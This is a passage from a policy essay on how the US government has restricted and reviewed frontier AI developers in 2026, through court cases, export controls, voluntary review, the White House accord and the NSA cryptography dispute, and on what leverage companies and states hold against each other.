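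Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

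On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

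### The June export order

The second dispute began on 2 June, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to develop a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners (Roll Call, 2026). By its own terms, the order did not authorise mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a government letter that barred all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access.

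The government said it feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards, a practice called jailbreaking. According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, officials had reportedly acted on a jailbreak report from Amazon and feared that China could get access. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen exposed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic thought that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

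The government never published the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* considers a 2018 export law the most likely basis for it. That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence. Officials have often used this power to restrict chip sales to China, but they had never used it so broadly before the letter.

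The Commerce Department withdrew its export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day. Anthropic had added filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks, and it promised to let the government test future models before release. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. If an approved model later caused harm, Anthropic might cite that statement in its defence.

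### Voluntary review and the White House commitment

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request and launched it widely only after officials agreed in July. The company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default" (RANE (2026)). In August the administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing new models but did not publish the text.

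Critics on the left and right describe the result as licensing. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies cannot treat a request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in June. Another Just Security article argues that courts would quickly block compulsory licensing that no existing law supports. But a court can do that only if somebody sues, and OpenAI complied instead.

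In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question matters for any transnational body because, if Washington forbade such sharing, an American company could not show its model to international inspectors without breaking its agreement with its own government.

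The White House accord of 29 September, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, left more of the decisions with the companies. Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI. Each company promised to set up internal controls, have an outside auditor check them, and create a board committee to read the auditor's reports.

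Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump also planned a committee of about ten people to oversee the accord. He praised the companies' "self-policing", while Amodei said they were still discussing how to address the risks. The accord allows for the possibility that Congress will later turn its steps into law. For now, an auditor who found a dangerous weakness would report it to directors of the company that created it.

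### The dispute over cryptography

The most recent dispute is about research. While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and told the government. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, said publicly that AI companies had disclosed such discoveries (PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026)). The agency urged organisations to switch to newer encryption.

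The New York Times reported the next day that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, and that it was unclear whether every company had stopped. VandeHei also wrote that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models, and he compared its role to a secret regulatory regime. On 8 December the NSA disputed that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

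In their joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies did not mention a request or a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards against the use of their models to develop attacks. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

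Both positions are reasonable, since a pause leaves fewer secrets to steal and continued research gives defenders more warning. The secrecy makes it difficult to hold anyone responsible for the choice. If a foreign government broke a widely used encryption method, the public could not tell whether a company had worked too slowly or officials had told it to stop.

### What companies can do against external control

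Anthropic has shown that a company can sue its own government and win at least part of its case. A company could not easily sue a transnational body that has immunity. It would instead have to challenge the national authority that enforced the body's decision, and the judges might rule that they could not review the decision itself.

Many treaties also let foreign investors bring claims against the host country before private arbitrators. Suppose an American company owned a data centre in Poland, which has such a treaty with the United States, and Poland closed the centre because the transnational body had withdrawn the company's licence. The company could claim compensation from Poland, which might have to pay even though it had closed the centre to comply with another treaty. The company could not bring the same kind of claim against the US government, because it would not be a foreign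 investor there.

Past investment claims against governments have had mixed results. The Swedish energy company Vattenfall brought one after Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations, and in 2021 Germany agreed to pay it about €1.4 billion. The tobacco company Philip Morris lost its claim over Uruguay's cigarette packaging rules in 2016. A general safety rule is easier to defend than the sudden closure of one company's site. The members of an AI body could exclude its decisions from such claims, just as a Pacific trade agreement lets its members exclude tobacco rules.

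Relocation is hard for a frontier developer. The company would have to move its researchers, find enough chips and export its model weights, and the US government could refuse an export licence for the weights. The June order applied to foreign users anywhere in the world, so moving the head office alone would not have helped Anthropic. Manus had already moved to Singapore when China stopped its sale to Meta. A small company with few chips and no finished model could leave much more easily.

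Companies can also withdraw their services or threaten to. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week in 2021, until the government agreed to amend a law that would have made it pay publishers. Canada passed a similar law in 2023 and did not give in when Facebook's owner, Meta, blocked news there. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said days later that it had no plans to leave. The threat would be stronger now that more businesses depend on OpenAI's models, but leaving Europe would also cost the company much more.

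AI companies and their leaders lobby both for and against regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. A transnational body would face lobbying in every member's capital as well as at its own headquarters.

### What states can do in return

Governments can fine a company, stop buying from it, refuse it chips, close their markets to it or use any shares they hold in it. The US government can also use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to prioritise defence contracts.

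Nationalisation is the most drastic response. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled two months later that he had no power to do so without Congress. President Wilson did have a law authorising his takeover of the railways, which lasted from 1917 to 1920. A president who wanted to take over an AI company permanently would therefore probably need a new law, and the Constitution would require fair compensation.

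Buying Anthropic and OpenAI would cost the government roughly $2.4 trillion. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts Anthropic's value at $965 billion in May, and OpenAI's reported value is $1.4 trillion. The government might pay less if its own restrictions had already reduced a company's value, though the owners would certainly challenge that in court.

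Even then, the government might not get what it wanted, because OpenAI rents most of its chips and researchers can resign from a nationalised company. A government that only wants to stop a project can do so more easily, as the June order showed. Nationalisation makes more sense if officials want to run the project themselves, perhaps to contribute it to a joint effort. It would also concentrate more power in the government and leave nobody else to blame if a model caused harm.

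### Why company leaders ask for international rules

Altman and Amodei may have asked the Security Council for common standards because they believe their own warnings about AI and do not want to slow down alone. But such rules could also help their companies.

They would make government decisions more predictable. In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent process set by law. After the controls ended, the company hoped its work with officials could lead to rules for the whole industry and become a template for global coordination. Bove pointed out that Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its models.

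Rules could also protect large companies from new competitors. AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, warns that government licensing could become a "competitive moat". A hypothetical licence fee of $50 million per model would equal 0.1% of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 but 10% of the budget of a company with $500 million. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found a similar effect after Europe's data protection law came into force in 2018. Websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers in the short run, and Google's market share grew relative to its rivals'.

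The leaders may still be sincere, since a rule can reduce danger and protect incumbents at the same time. The rule's design matters more than their motives. A body that charged companies in proportion to their compute and exempted small training runs would put most of the cost on the largest developers. A ban on new large models, like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would instead favour them.

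AI companies' reactions to specific laws are better evidence of their views on regulation than their speeches. While Altman was calling for global regulation in 2023, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required safety plans for the most expensive models and let the state sue developers over serious harm. OpenAI opposed it and said such rules should be federal. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but he vetoed it.
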